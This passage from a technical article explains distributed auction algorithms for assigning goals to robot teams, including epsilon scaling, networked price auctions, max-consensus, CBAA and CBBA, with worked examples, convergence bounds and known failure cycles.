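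*Epsilon scaling* combines the shorter price wars of a large epsilon with the good total of a small one. The team runs the auction with a large epsilon, discards the assignment but keeps the prices, and runs it again with a smaller epsilon, repeating until epsilon is small enough. Programs typically divide epsilon by 4 to 10 each time. The early runs quickly bring the prices close to their final levels, so the last run has little left to do. A team that runs out of time can stop after an early run and use its rougher assignment, as *New Auction Algorithms for Path Planning, Network Transport, and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

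With scaling, the worst-case computing time is proportional to n·m·log(nC), where m is the number of agent-goal pairs in which the agent can take the goal. Doubling the benefits now adds a little to the time instead of doubling it. If every agent can take every goal, m is n², and the bound is slightly worse than the n³ of the Hungarian method, which also has a distributed version that needs no epsilon. If each of 100 agents can take only five goals, m is 500 instead of 10,000, and the bound is 20 times lower.

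In tests that Bertsekas reported in 1990, his auction program was faster than three rival programs on almost all random problems with up to several thousand agents, and its lead was largest when each agent had few possible goals. He conceded in 2023 that assessments differ on how the auction compares with the best Hungarian-type programs.

Scaling doesn't always help. In the running example, the first run, with epsilon at 6, left the prices at 7, 7 and 11. If the agents drop their goals and bid again from those prices with epsilon at 0.25, they need eight more bids to reach the total of 21, so scaling takes 11 bids in all, compared with four for the plain auction. The price of goal 3 was too high after the first run, and the other two prices had to catch up. Scaling has a further drawback for a team spread over a network, because the agents have to find out that one run has ended before they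 can start the next.

Good starting prices can also come from an earlier problem. If the goals or the agents have moved only slightly since the last assignment, the old prices are nearly right, and Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, reports that reusing them often saves a lot of computation. He also proposes a more direct way to end price wars, in which the agents involved form a coalition and raise all the contested prices together by one large step. In the three-agent price war, they would raise the prices of goals 1 and 2 straight to just above 10, and the next bid would end the war. But this requires detecting the war and identifying the coalition's members, and Bertsekas acknowledges that this version is less suited to distributed computing.

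The ordinary auction suits parallel computation because all the agents without a goal can bid at the same time. The time saved depends on how many such agents there are. In Bertsekas's 1988 tests, on problems with hundreds or thousands of agents, only about ten were bidding at once on average. Most agents settled early, leaving a few to compete until the auction ended.

### Prices without a shared list

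All of this assumes that every agent can look up the current prices. In the 1979 version, each goal has its own computer, which collects the bids for that goal, picks the winner and announces the new price. A goal such as a building to be searched has no computer. Later parallel versions kept the prices in memory that all processors could read, but a team of robots with short-range radios has no shared memory.

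Zavlanos, Spesivtsev and Pappas (2008), in *A Distributed Auction Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, removed the shared list. Each agent keeps its own copy of the price of every goal, together with the name of the highest bidder it knows of. In every round it does the following:

1. It compares its list with its neighbours' lists and adopts the highest price it finds for each goal, along with that bidder's name.
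2. If its list now names someone else as the highest bidder for its own goal, it has lost the goal. It then bids for the best goal at the prices it knows, by the same rule as before, and enters its new price and its own name in its list.
3. Otherwise it keeps its goal.

Two agents may bid the same price for a goal before they hear from each other. Neither would then see a higher price, so both would keep the goal. Zavlanos and colleagues therefore number the agents and let the highest-numbered agent win every tie.

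This example uses the line A–B–C again, with epsilon at 0.25. All three agents bid at the start because none has a goal. The lists show the prices of goals 1, 2 and 3 after the agents exchange messages in each round.

| Round | Bids | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: goal 1 at 1.25; B: goal 1 at 6.25; C: goal 2 at 1.25 | 6.25, 0, 0 | 6.25, 1.25, 0 | 6.25, 1.25, 0 |
| 2 | A: goal 2 at 5.5 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | 6.25, 1.25, 0 |
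| 3 | none | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 |
| 4 | C: goal 3 at 3.75 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 |
| 5 | none | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 |

The assignment and the prices are the same as in the auction with a shared list. Agent A bid for goal 2 in round 2 without knowing that agent C already held it, and for two rounds both believed the goal was theirs. At the end of round 3, C learned that it no longer held goal 2 and moved to goal 3.

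Outdated prices cause delay but don't weaken the nε bound. Prices only go up, so an old price is never above the current one. An agent with old prices may therefore underestimate the prices of its alternatives and bid too little, but it never bids too much. When the current prices arrive, the alternatives can only look worse, so an agent that still holds its goal is still within ε of its best choice. Zavlanos and colleagues prove that the auction ends after a finite number of rounds, within nε of the best total, even if links appear and disappear, as long as the network stays connected.

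Their bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

Δ · n² · (largest benefit − smallest benefit) / ε,

where Δ is the network diameter. In the worst case, all the agents value the goals almost equally and raise each price in steps of epsilon, which takes up to n² times the range of benefits divided by epsilon. Each of those bids may then need Δ rounds to reach the agents at the far end. For the line with three agents, the expression comes to 2 × 9 × 36 = 648, and the auction took five rounds. For a hundred robots along a pipeline it is 99 times as large as for a hundred robots that can all hear one another. Halving epsilon doubles it.

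The agents also need to know when to stop. Zavlanos and colleagues consider the auction finished when no agent's prices have changed for Δ rounds, but an agent cannot check this from its own list alone. In the example, Δ is 2 and A's list does not change in rounds 3 and 4, yet C's bid for goal 3 reaches A in round 5. An agent that sees only its own list has to wait for its news to reach the far end of the network and for an answer to come back, which takes about twice as many rounds as the network's diameter.

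Zavlanos and colleagues simulated teams of up to 100 agents with random benefits between 0 and 1, and compared the results with the Hungarian method. They tested a line, a network in which each agent could reach half the others, and one in which every agent could reach all the others. The line was the slowest, as expected from the bound. With epsilon at 0.1, the loss depended on the network, because the network affects who bids first, but it stayed below 0.9, compared with a bound of 10 for 100 agents. With epsilon at 0.001, the loss was below 0.01 and the differences between networks nearly disappeared. The auction was much faster than the Hungarian method with a large epsilon and slower with a small one. These times came from a simulation on one computer. On real radios, each round also includes the time to send and receive the lists, so the line would probably compare even worse.

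### Unequal numbers of agents and goals

If there are more goals than agents, some goals stay unassigned, and the starting prices matter. Suppose one agent can choose between a goal worth 10 with a starting price of 5 and a goal worth 9 with a starting price of 0. It takes the second goal because its net value is 9 and the first goal's is 5, so the team gets 1 less than the optimum however small epsilon is. The n-epsilon bound holds if all prices start at zero, because every goal that nobody has bid for still has a price of zero.

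The algorithm of Zavlanos and colleagues allows more goals than agents, and they state that it can start from any prices. But their proof of the n-epsilon bound leaves out the prices of unassigned goals, which is correct only if those prices are zero. A team with more goals than agents should therefore start all prices at zero.

Epsilon scaling starts every run after the first with the prices from the run before, so it cannot be used if prices must start from zero. Bertsekas (2025), in *Auction Algorithms for Path Planning, Network Transport, and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a remedy he and two colleagues published in 1993, the reverse auction. After the ordinary auction, the price of each goal without a holder falls until the goal either attracts an agent or is priced no higher than the lowest-priced goal that had a holder when the price cuts began. In the example with one agent, the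 agent's bid raises the price of the goal worth 9 to 4 + ε. With a small epsilon, the price of the goal worth 10 would then fall from 5 to 4 + ε, and the agent would switch to that goal.

With more agents than goals, the auction as described so far never ends. Some agent is always without a goal, so it bids, displaces another agent, and prices rise forever. Nothing in the algorithm shows whether a problem is impossible or just slow to solve. The 1979 version avoids endless bidding by letting an agent stop when no goal has a positive net value for it. If goal 3 is removed from the running example, the first three bids are the same as before. C's net values are then −2.25 and −0.5, so it drops out, leaving A on goal 2 and B on goal 1 with the best possible total of 18. Each agent can apply this rule using only its own price list, so the rule would fit the networked version too, although Zavlanos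 and colleagues assume at least as many goals as agents.

For whole-number benefits, epsilon now has to be below one divided by the number of goals. Bertsekas shows why with two goals and three agents, X, Y and Z. X can do only goal 1, for a benefit of 2. Y can do either goal, for a benefit of 3. Z can do only goal 2, for a benefit of 1. The best total is 5, with X on goal 1 and Y on goal 2. Suppose epsilon is 0.5 and Z bids first. Z raises the price of goal 2 to 1.5, which is more than the goal is worth to it. Y prefers goal 1 and raises its price to 2. Goal 1 then has a net value of zero for X, so X drops out and the total is 4. If epsilon is 0.4, Y raises the price of goal 1 only to 1.8. X still gains from bidding and takes goal 1, Y moves to goal 2, and the total is 5.

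Spare agents also cause the longest price wars, because prices have to rise until the surplus agents give up. In an extreme case Bertsekas worked out in 1979, there is one more agent than goals, and every benefit is M except one, which is M − 1. With N goals and epsilon at 1/(N + 1), the auction takes at most M(N² + N) bids, and it comes close to that limit when N and M are large. For ten goals worth 100 each, the limit is 11,000 bids, although almost any choice of ten agents would give the best total. A team can avoid such wars by doing without prices and letting each agent bid its plain benefit, but it then loses the n-epsilon bound.

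## Agreeing on the highest bid

On the line A–B–C, the price auction found the best total, 21, but it needed five rounds and a small enough epsilon. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) uses neither prices nor epsilon. Each agent immediately bids its full benefit for a goal, and the team only has to find out whose bid is highest. On the same line, CBAA takes two rounds and reaches a total of 16.

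### Max-consensus

The procedure for finding the highest bid is max-consensus. Every agent starts with a number. In each round it sends its current number to its neighbours, then keeps the largest of its own number and the ones it has received:

xᵢ(t + 1) = the largest of xᵢ(t) and xⱼ(t) over all neighbours j of agent i.

Suppose the agents on the line A–B–C start with their benefits for goal 1, which are 10, 9 and 4. After one round they hold 10, 10 and 9. After two rounds they all hold 10.

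The procedure works because agents only copy numbers, so none can end up with more than the highest starting number, 10, and an agent that has 10 never replaces it with a smaller number. The 10 therefore spreads one hop per round, reaching every agent within t hops of A after t rounds. No two agents are further apart than the network diameter, so the team needs at most that many rounds, whatever numbers it starts with. The exact number of rounds is the distance from the agent with the highest number to the agent farthest from it, as Stich, Perner and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergence Time Distributions for Max-Consensus over Unreliable Networks*. If B had started with the highest number, one round would have been enough.

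Repeated messages don't change the result. An agent that hears 10 twice, or by two different routes, still holds 10, whereas an average would be wrong if it counted an agent twice. To agree on the highest bids for many goals, the agents send a list with one number per goal and keep the highest value for each.

### What the agents agree on

Choi, Brunet and How's central idea was to apply max-consensus only to the bids. In Brunet's terms, the agents converge on the assignment rather than on the fleet's situational awareness.

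Suppose C has the wrong position for goal 1 and values it at 12 instead of 4. C then wins goal 1, A moves to goal 2 and B gets goal 3. The true total is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, which is 2 less than it would be without C's mistake, but every goal still has exactly one agent. When each agent solved the whole problem for itself, a single out-of-date number led both A and B to choose goal 1 and left goal 2 with nobody.

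The agents never detect C's error, though they might have corrected it if they had first agreed on the position of goal 1. Agreeing on bids prevents conflicts between agents with different information, but it doesn't improve that information.

### CBAA step by step

Agent i keeps two things: a mark xᵢⱼ for each goal j, which is 1 if the agent currently holds the goal and 0 if not, and a winning-bid list, in which yᵢⱼ is the highest bid it knows of for goal j. All of these start at zero. Each round begins with bidding:

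1. An agent that already holds a goal does nothing.
2. Any other agent looks for *valid* goals, which are those with cᵢⱼ > yᵢⱼ. These are the goals for which its own benefit beats the highest bid it knows of.
3. If it has any valid goals, it takes the one with the largest benefit. It sets xᵢⱼ to 1 and writes cᵢⱼ into its list as the new highest bid.

The agents then exchange lists:

4. Each agent sends its list to its neighbours and receives theirs.
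5. For every goal, it keeps the largest number among its own list and the lists it has received.
6. If the largest number for the goal it holds is another agent's bid, it sets xᵢⱼ back to 0 and is free to bid again in the next round.

For the running example on the line A–B–C, these lists show the highest known bids for goals 1, 2 and 3 after the exchange in each round.

| Round | Bids | A's list | B's list | C's list |
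|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: goal 1 at 10; B: goal 1 at 9; C: goal 2 at 5 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 |
| 2 | B: goal 3 at 1 | 10, 5, 1 | 10, 5, 1 | 10, 5, 1 |

In the first exchange, B learns that A has bid 10 for goal 1, so it gives up that goal. It also learns that C has bid 5 for goal 2, which beats the 3 that goal 2 is worth to B. Only goal 3 is still valid, and B takes it for a benefit of 1. After the second exchange, the three lists are the same. A has goal 1, B has goal 3 and C has goal 2, for a total benefit of 16.

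This is the same assignment that fixing the largest benefit first produced, because both methods ignore how good each agent's alternatives are. The bids in the price auction do reflect those alternatives. CBAA's total is always at least half the best possible total, but here it falls short of 21 wherever the agents are in the network.

CBAA needs fewer bids than the price auction. An agent's benefit for a goal is fixed and the highest bid it has listed for that goal can only rise, so once a goal stops being valid for an agent, it stays invalid. Each agent therefore bids for each goal at most once, however large the benefits are. In the price war over two good goals and a worthless one, the price auction took about a thousand bids with epsilon at 0.01. CBAA takes at most five if the agents can all hear one another and the highest-numbered agent wins ties.

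The rule against bidding again for a lost goal is needed to guarantee agreement. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) models this family of auctions in software that searches small cases, such as three agents and two items, for sequences of messages that break a stated property. When agents could bid again for items they had lost, the software found cases in which the agents never agreed.

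The agents' positions in the network also affect the number of rounds. If the same three agents stand in the order B–A–C, B doesn't hear about C's bid for goal 2 in the first exchange. It bids 3 for goal 2 in round 2, finds out that C has bid 5, and takes goal 3 only in round 3. C hears about that in round 4. The diameter is still 2 and the total is still 16, but the team needs twice as many rounds because B uses a round to bid on a goal it could not win.

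### Equal numbers and real benefits

In step 6, an agent must not mistake its own returning bid for a rival's. B copies A's bid of 10 into its own list in the first exchange and sends it back to A in the second. The code in Space Simulator's *Adding a Custom Plugin*, a tutorial that implements CBAA for simulated robots, handles this by letting an agent keep its goal if the neighbour's number is no higher than its own. But two agents with exactly equal benefits would then both keep the goal. Lott and Honary avoid this in their version by putting the bidder's name beside each bid and using a fixed rule for ties, as the networked price auction does.

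Exact ties are unlikely when benefits come from measured distances. The Space Simulator code computes a benefit by multiplying the amount of work at a goal by 0.999^t, where t is the time in seconds the robot needs to reach the goal and finish the work. A robot that needs 100 seconds for a job of size 10 would bid about 9.05, and one that needs 200 seconds about 8.19. Ties are more likely among robots that start from the same place at the same speed, and it is common to launch a whole team from one base.

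### Several goals per agent

Each agent in CBAA takes one goal without considering what it might do next. If three goals lie close together, CBAA sends three agents, even if one could visit them all on a single trip. Running CBAA repeatedly lets each agent add one goal per run, but in Brunet's tests this gave much worse assignments than the bundle algorithm and took longer to converge.

Agents could also bid for groups of goals as single items. Hunt, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *A Consensus-Based Grouping Algorithm for Multi-agent Cooperative Task Allocation with Complex Requirements*, point out that this complicates choosing the winners. Ten goals can form 1,023 groups, many of which overlap, so accepting one bid rules out others.

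The consensus-based bundle algorithm, CBBA, lets an agent plan for a group but bid for each goal separately. The agent keeps its goals in two orders. The *bundle* lists them in the order in which the agent added them, and the *path* lists them in the order in which it will visit them. To value a new goal j, the agent tries it at every position in its current path and takes the position that raises its total reward most:

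cᵢⱼ = the largest value, over all positions n, of S(path with j inserted at n) − S(path),

where S is the total reward for a path. This increase is the goal's marginal gain, and it is also the agent's bid. As in CBAA, a goal is valid only if the bid beats the highest one on the agent's list. The agent adds the valid goal with the largest gain to the end of its bundle and to the best position in its path, records the bid, and computes the remaining gains again with the longer path. It stops when the bundle is full or when it has no valid goals left.

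The earlier line example, with a third goal added at −3, shows how this works. Robot A is at position 0, robot B is at position 9, and the other two goals are at 2 and 5. Each goal is worth 10 and loses a tenth of its value for each unit of time before a robot arrives. The robots can exchange messages.

A adds the goal at 2 first, for a gain of 8.10. The goal at 5 would then add 5.90. The goal at −3 would add 4.78 if A visited it after the goal at 2. Visiting it first would earn 7.29 but delay the goal at 2 until time 8, for a net gain of only 3.49. A therefore adds the goal at 5, then the goal at −3, which it would now reach at time 13. B builds its bundle in the same way.

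| Round 1 | First in bundle | Second in bundle | Third in bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | goal at 2, bid 8.10 | goal at 5, bid 5.90 | goal at −3, bid 2.54 |
| B | goal at 5, bid 6.56 | goal at 2, bid 4.78 | goal at −3, bid 2.82 |

Each robot has planned to visit all three goals. In these bundles, the robots added goals in the same order they plan to visit them, but the two orders can differ. If the goal at 5 were worth 20, A would add it first, for 11.81, and then insert the goal at 2 in front of it, because stopping there on the way adds no time.

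### Releasing goals

When the robots exchange lists, A loses the goal at 5 to B's bid of 6.56 and the goal at −3 to B's bid of 2.82. B loses the goal at 2 to A's bid of 8.10. The goal at 2 came second in B's bundle, so B must also release the goal at −3, which came third, even though B has the highest bid for it.

An agent that loses a goal must also release the goals it added to its bundle afterwards, because each bid depends on the goals added earlier. For example, agent A bid 2.54 for the goal at −3 because it expected to drive to 5 first and arrive at time 13. Without the goal at 5, A can arrive at time 7, and the goal at −3 is worth 4.78 to it. If A had to keep its old bid, B would win the goal at −3 and arrive at time 12, and the team would earn about 17.5. An agent can keep the goals it added before the lost one, because it computed those bids without the lost goal.

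In round 2, A bids 4.78 for the goal at −3, and B, whose route is no shorter, bids 2.82 again. A wins and now visits the goals at 2 and −3, while B visits the goal at 5. The total is 19.44, the best possible here. Because its gain had risen above the highest bid, A was allowed to return to a goal it had lost.

Under this rule, the agent releases the later goals without checking whether their value has changed. B's bid was the same both times because the goal at 2 was on its way to −3. An agent that loses the first of ten goals in its bundle must release the other nine and bid for them again.

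Releasing is safe only under diminishing marginal gains, the condition that CBBA's guarantee also needs. Mirzaei and Esposito give a counterexample with two agents and two goals. The first agent values goal 1 at 10 and then, with goal 1 in its bundle, values goal 2 at 30. The second agent values goal 2 at 10 and then, with goal 2 in its bundle, values goal 1 at 20. When they exchange lists, the second agent's 20 beats the first agent's 10 for goal 1, and the first agent's 30 beats the second agent's 10 for goal 2. Each agent has lost the first goal in its bundle, so each releases the other goal too. The agents then build the same bundles again, and the cycle repeats forever. In their tests, the auction failed in this way only when both gains could grow and agents released their later goals.

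### Why max-consensus is not enough

Max-consensus never replaces a number with a smaller one. This works in CBAA, where a bid stands until another agent beats it, but not in CBBA, where an agent can withdraw or lower a bid.

To see the problem, suppose A is again at position 0 with the same three goals, but now communicates with B and C over the line A–B–C. B can do only the goal at 5, which it values at 4, and C can do only the goal at 2, which it values at 9. A's initial bundle is the same as before and includes a bid of 5.90 for the goal at 5. In round 2, A learns through B that C has bid 9 for the goal at 2. That was the first goal in A's bundle, so A releases the whole bundle and rebuilds it. A's most valuable goal is now the one at −3, with a gain of 7.29. If A goes there first, it reaches the goal at 5 at time 11, so that goal adds only 3.14, which is less than B's bid of 4.

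With plain max-consensus, B would never get that chance. When A's new bid of 3.14 arrived in round 3, B and C would both still have the old 5.90 on their lists and would keep it because it is larger. B would also send the 5.90 back to A, and the team would agree on a bid that A had withdrawn. If A had been too busy to bid for the goal again, nobody would go there, because any other bid would have to beat 5.90.

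CBBA repairs this by adding information about who made each bid and how fresh the news is. The agents exchange three lists:

- the highest known bid for each goal
- the name of the agent that made it
- a *timestamp* for every other agent, which shows how recent the news from that agent is

An agent's timestamp for a neighbour is the time of that neighbour's last message. Its timestamp for an agent further away is the latest one that any of its neighbours has for that agent. On the line, B hears from A directly and C hears about A only through B, so C's information about A is always one round older than B's.

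Here are the three agents' records for the goal at 5 after each round of CBBA.

| Round | A's record | B's record | C's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at 5.90 | A at 5.90 | B at 4 |
| 2 | nobody | A at 5.90 | A at 5.90 |
| 3 | A at 3.14 | A at 3.14 | A at 5.90 |
| 4 | B at 4 | B at 4 | B at 4 |

In round 3, B accepts the lower figure of 3.14 because it comes from A and concerns A's own bid. C also sends B the old figure of 5.90, which B ignores because C's information about A is older than B's. In round 4, B bids 4. C still lists A at the higher 5.90, but B ignores this for the same reason. C accepts B's bid of 4, although it is lower, because B has newer information about A. After four rounds the records agree, and A goes to −3, B to 5 and C to 2.

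### Update, reset and leave

For each goal in a neighbour's message, the receiving agent can *update* its record by copying the sender's bid and name, *reset* it so that the goal has no bid and no holder, or *leave* it unchanged. The choice depends on which agent the sender and the receiver each believe is the winner. In the table below, M is a third agent, and "newer" means that the sender's news from M is more recent than the receiver's. If a condition does not hold and the table gives no alternative, the receiver leaves its record unchanged.

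| Sender believes the winner is | Receiver believes: receiver | Receiver believes: sender | Receiver believes: M | Receiver believes: nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | update if the bid is higher | update | update if newer, or if the bid is higher | update |
| Receiver | leave | reset | reset if newer | leave |
| M | update if newer and the bid is higher | update if newer, otherwise reset | update if newer | update if newer |
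| Nobody | leave | update | update if newer | leave |

The table leaves out the case where the sender believes that M is the winner and the receiver believes that a fourth agent, N, is the winner. The receiver updates if the sender has more recent information from M and also has either more recent information from N or a higher bid. If the sender's information is more recent from N but older from M, the receiver resets.

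Most of the cells follow from two ideas. An agent knows its own bids best, so when a neighbour reports its own bid, the receiver replaces whatever it had recorded for that neighbour, even if the new bid is lower. When the neighbour reports another agent's bid, the receiver keeps whichever report is more recent.

Agents reset records that cannot be right. Suppose the sender believes that the receiver holds a goal, while the receiver believes that the sender does. Each knows that it doesn't hold the goal itself, so both beliefs are wrong. This can happen when two agents release the same goal and their messages cross. Resetting the records opens the goal to new bids.

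If an update or a reset removes a goal from an agent's bundle, the agent also releases every goal it added after that one. The next round of bidding then begins.

Small changes to these rules can bring back the original problem. *A Dynamic Task Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous UUV Swarms* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses CBBA's rules for underwater vehicles, but its printed table has "or" instead of "and" in the rule for when the sender believes M is winning and the receiver believes it is winning itself. With "or", a higher bid would be enough on its own, however old it was. In round 4 of the example, B would give up the goal at 5 because C was still passing on A's withdrawn bid of 5.90.

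### How much the agents send

When there are as many agents as goals, CBBA's three lists together are three times as long as CBAA's single list. For a large team, they are still far shorter than a full table of benefits. In the standard algorithm, every agent broadcasts its lists in every round, even if they haven't changed.

*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent broadcast only when its list of bids or its list of winners has changed. In the two-round CBAA run above, A would have nothing new to send in round 2. In simulations with 5 to 50 agents in a square 100 metres wide, where agents could hear each other within 10 metres, this version needed up to 52% fewer broadcasts than standard CBBA and reached the same assignments in the same number of rounds. The savings grew as the team approached agreement, because fewer lists were still changing.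 The proof assumes a fixed, connected network and agents that exchange messages in step. Under those conditions an agent can safely treat a neighbour's silence as no change, but on a real radio link the neighbour may be out of range.

Lott and Honary shorten the messages by having robots send only the entries that have changed. In their version of CBAA, a robot that gives up a goal sends a release message, which clears a record only if the record still shows that robot's old claim. A late release message therefore cannot erase a better bid that another robot has made in the meantime.

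This method does not depend on movement. *Distributed Resource Selection for Self-Organising Cloud-Edge Systems* (2025) adapts it to computing, mainly by removing travel. The agents are programs that manage computing resources, and the goals are microservices, the small programs that together make up an application. Each agent bids its utility for hosting a microservice, and the agents exchange bids, winners and timestamps much as the drones do.

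## What the guarantees say, premise by premise

In 2009 Choi, Brunet and How proved two theorems about CBBA. The first is that CBBA reaches the same assignment as *sequential greedy*, the central procedure that repeatedly fixes the agent-goal pair with the largest remaining gain. The number of rounds it needs is at most the number of assignments times the network diameter. The second is that the total benefit of this assignment is at least half the best possible. Both theorems assume diminishing marginal gains, and each has further conditions that real teams often fail to meet.

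### The same assignment as sequential greedy

The proof of the first theorem follows the pairs in the order in which the central procedure would fix them.

1. Take the largest gain anywhere in the team, say A's 10 for goal 1. In the first round A puts goal 1 first in its bundle. Gains never grow, so no other agent can ever bid more than 10 for it. A never has to release goal 1 either, because an agent releases a goal only after losing that goal or one it added earlier.
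2. After as many rounds as the network diameter, A's bid is on every agent's list, and all the agents plan around it.
3. The largest remaining gain is now in the position that A's 10 was in. Its owner adds that goal directly after the goals already settled, and nobody can beat the bid. Another diameter's worth of rounds spreads the news and clears out older bids that conflict with it.
4. The same argument applies to the next pair, and so on until no gain is left.

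Three assignments on the line A–B–C, which has a diameter of 2, therefore take at most six rounds. The CBAA run on that line took two rounds and the CBBA run took four. Unlike the limit for the price auction, this limit doesn't depend on the size of the benefits or on an epsilon. It can still be large. A hundred robots along a pipeline with a hundred goals could in theory need 9,900 rounds.

CBBA is usually much faster than its limit because it settles many pairs at once. Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017) simulated missions with 200 goals in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*. Auctions that sold one goal at a time needed roughly as many rounds as the number of goals times the network diameter. CBBA needed far fewer, since most conflicts arise between agents close together in the network, which can settle them without waiting for the whole team.

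The proof requires each agent to clear and rebuild its bundle at the start of every round, even if it has lost nothing. This condition is easy to miss, but *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012) calls it necessary for the guarantees. Suppose an out-of-date bid keeps an agent from its best goal, so it takes its second choice. When the old bid disappears, the agent should put the better goal first. If it only adds goals to the end of its old bundle, it will value the better goal as an extra stop, bid too little and perhaps lose it.

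### At least half the best total

The second theorem is easiest to prove when each agent takes one goal. Each pair the greedy procedure chooses uses up one agent and one goal, so it can block at most two pairs of the best assignment, the one with the same agent and the one with the same goal. If neither was already blocked, both were still available when the procedure made this choice, so neither is worth more than the chosen pair. If an earlier choice had blocked one of them, the same argument applies to that earlier choice. Every pair of the best assignment is either chosen or blocked, so the best total is at most twice the greedy total.

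When agents can take any number of goals, the argument compares the greedy assignment G with the best assignment O:

1. Give every agent its goals from O on top of its goals from G. Extra goals never lower an agent's total, so the combined total is at least the total of O.
2. Consider one goal j that O gives to agent i. On top of everything i holds in G, goal j adds no more than it would have added when the procedure fixed j, because i held fewer goals then.
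3. At that moment the procedure chose the largest gain available. So the amount j would have added for i is no more than the amount the team actually gained from j.
4. Added up over all goals, the goals from O contribute at most the total of G a second time. The total of O is therefore at most twice the total of G.

Step 2 uses diminishing marginal gains. The argument also assumes that an agent's total depends only on which goals it holds, not on the order in which it added them.

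A team of two can come very close to the worst case:

| Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 |
| B | 9.9 | 0 |

Greedy assigns A to goal 1 for a value of 10, which leaves B with goal 2, worth nothing to B. The best assignment sends A to goal 2 and B to goal 1, each for 9.9, for a total of 19.8. Greedy achieves 50.5% of that total, or about 50.05% if both 9.9s are replaced with 9.99. The same loss occurs when A may take both goals, if goal 2 expires while A is busy with goal 1.

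Typical losses are smaller than the worst case. In the three-agent example, greedy reached 16 out of 21, or 76%. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues, 2011) reports that CBBA achieves at least 50% of the optimum, and usually over 90% in simulations.

The 50% guarantee is stated with diminishing gains as its only condition, but a limit on bundle size can lower it. Suppose A and B may each take two goals. To A, goals P, Q and R are worth 10 each and S is worth 5. Q and R don't overlap with each other, but each overlaps with P and loses half its worth once A holds P. To B, P is worth 10, S is worth 5, and Q and R are worth nothing. Ties can lead greedy to give A goal P for 10 and then goal S for 5. A's bundle is then full and B can add nothing, so the total is 15. The best plan gives Q and R to A and P and S to B, for 35.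 Greedy reaches only 43% of that even though all gains diminish, and a tiny change to the numbers would produce the same outcome without ties. A general result that Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey published in 1978 guarantees at least one third when both agents and goals have limits. The 50% guarantee holds when each agent takes one goal, when bundles have no limit, or when goals don't affect one another's worth.

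### The claim of 1 − 1/e

Some papers credit auctions of this kind with a better minimum, 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The claim comes from work on computer networks by Esposito, Di Paola and Matta, *On Distributed Virtual Network Embedding with Guarantees*. A customer asks for a virtual network, a set of virtual machines with links between them. Physical machines, possibly owned by different firms, bid to host the virtual ones, and those with more spare capacity bid more. The 63% applies to the placement of the machines, and covers the links too only if each virtual link runs over at most one physical link. Esposito and colleagues also prove that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

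Mirzaei and Esposito later repeated the 63% figure as a property of the whole family of auctions, but the two-agent table is a counterexample. All its gains diminish and the auction follows its rules exactly, yet the total is 50.5% of the best. Esposito and colleagues attribute their improvement to a weaker condition on the bids than the one CBBA needs. A weaker condition can't raise the guaranteed minimum for the same procedure, because every case that meets the stronger condition also meets the weaker one.

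The problem seems to be the theorem that their proof borrows, which is about choosing a limited number of items from one set. Greedy choice guarantees 63% (1 − 1/e) there, but only half when each goal can go to at most one agent. Jan Vondrák showed in 2008 that a randomised central method can reach 63% for problems like this one, but it is much more elaborate than fixing the largest gain first, so half is the figure to plan with for a robot team that runs CBBA.

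### Goals that become worth more

In the endless auction that Mirzaei and Esposito found, each agent's second goal was worth more to it than its first. The team earned nothing, although it would have earned 40 if agent 1 had taken both goals.

Ordinary fuel costs are enough to produce that case. Suppose robot X is at position 0 on a line and robot Y is at 19. There are goals at 8 and 10, each worth 20, and each unit of travel costs 1. For X, the goal at 8 is worth 20 − 8 = 12, and the goal at 10 then adds 18 because it is only 2 units further. For Y, the goal at 10 is worth 20 − 9 = 11, and the goal at 8 then adds 18. Both robots run CBBA and receive each other's messages in every round.

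| Round | X's bids, in order | Y's bids, in order | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal at 8: 12; goal at 10: 18 | goal at 10: 11; goal at 8: 18 | Each loses its first goal and releases the other |
| 2 | goal at 10: 10; goal at 8: 20 | goal at 8: 9; goal at 10: 20 | Each loses its first goal and releases the other |
| 3 | goal at 8: 12 | goal at 10: 11 | No conflict |
| 4 | same as round 1 | same as round 1 | Same as round 1 |

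In round 2, X believes that Y holds the goal at 8 with a bid of 18, so it takes the goal at 10 first. The goal at 8 is then on its way and adds no travel, so X can bid the full 20 and beat Y's 18. In round 3, each robot still has the other's bid of 20 on its list and can't beat it. The robots briefly hold one goal each, for a total of 23. Then they exchange bids, which replaces the 20s with 11 and 12. Each robot calculates that it would gain 18 by taking the other's goal, and the cycle starts over. If X took both goals, the team would earn 30.

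It would help if the agents could recognise such a cycle and stop. Johnson and colleagues argued in 2017 that there is no quick way to do this in general, because a cycle can involve any number of goals and agents, and a team that breaks out of one cycle can fall into another.

### Capped and warped bids

The simplest fix is to change the benefits so that they do diminish. A robot can reduce each goal's benefit according to its distance from the robot's starting point, ignoring the goals it already holds. X then values the goals at 12 and 10, Y values them at 9 and 11, and each robot wins one goal after a single exchange. But the total is 23 instead of 30, because neither robot's values account for the goals being close together.

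Choi, Brunet and How proposed another repair in their 2009 paper, a cap over time. An agent's bid for a goal in one round can't exceed its bid for the same goal in the round before:

bid in round t = the smaller of the gain in round t and the bid in round t − 1.

This stops the cycle but can also stop the agents from doing anything useful. Johnson and colleagues considered an oscillation in which each agent's second goal is worth nothing to it without the first. After round 1 both agents have been outbid on their first goal, so neither bids in round 2. The cap then holds both agents' bids on both goals at zero in every later round, so neither goal is ever done.

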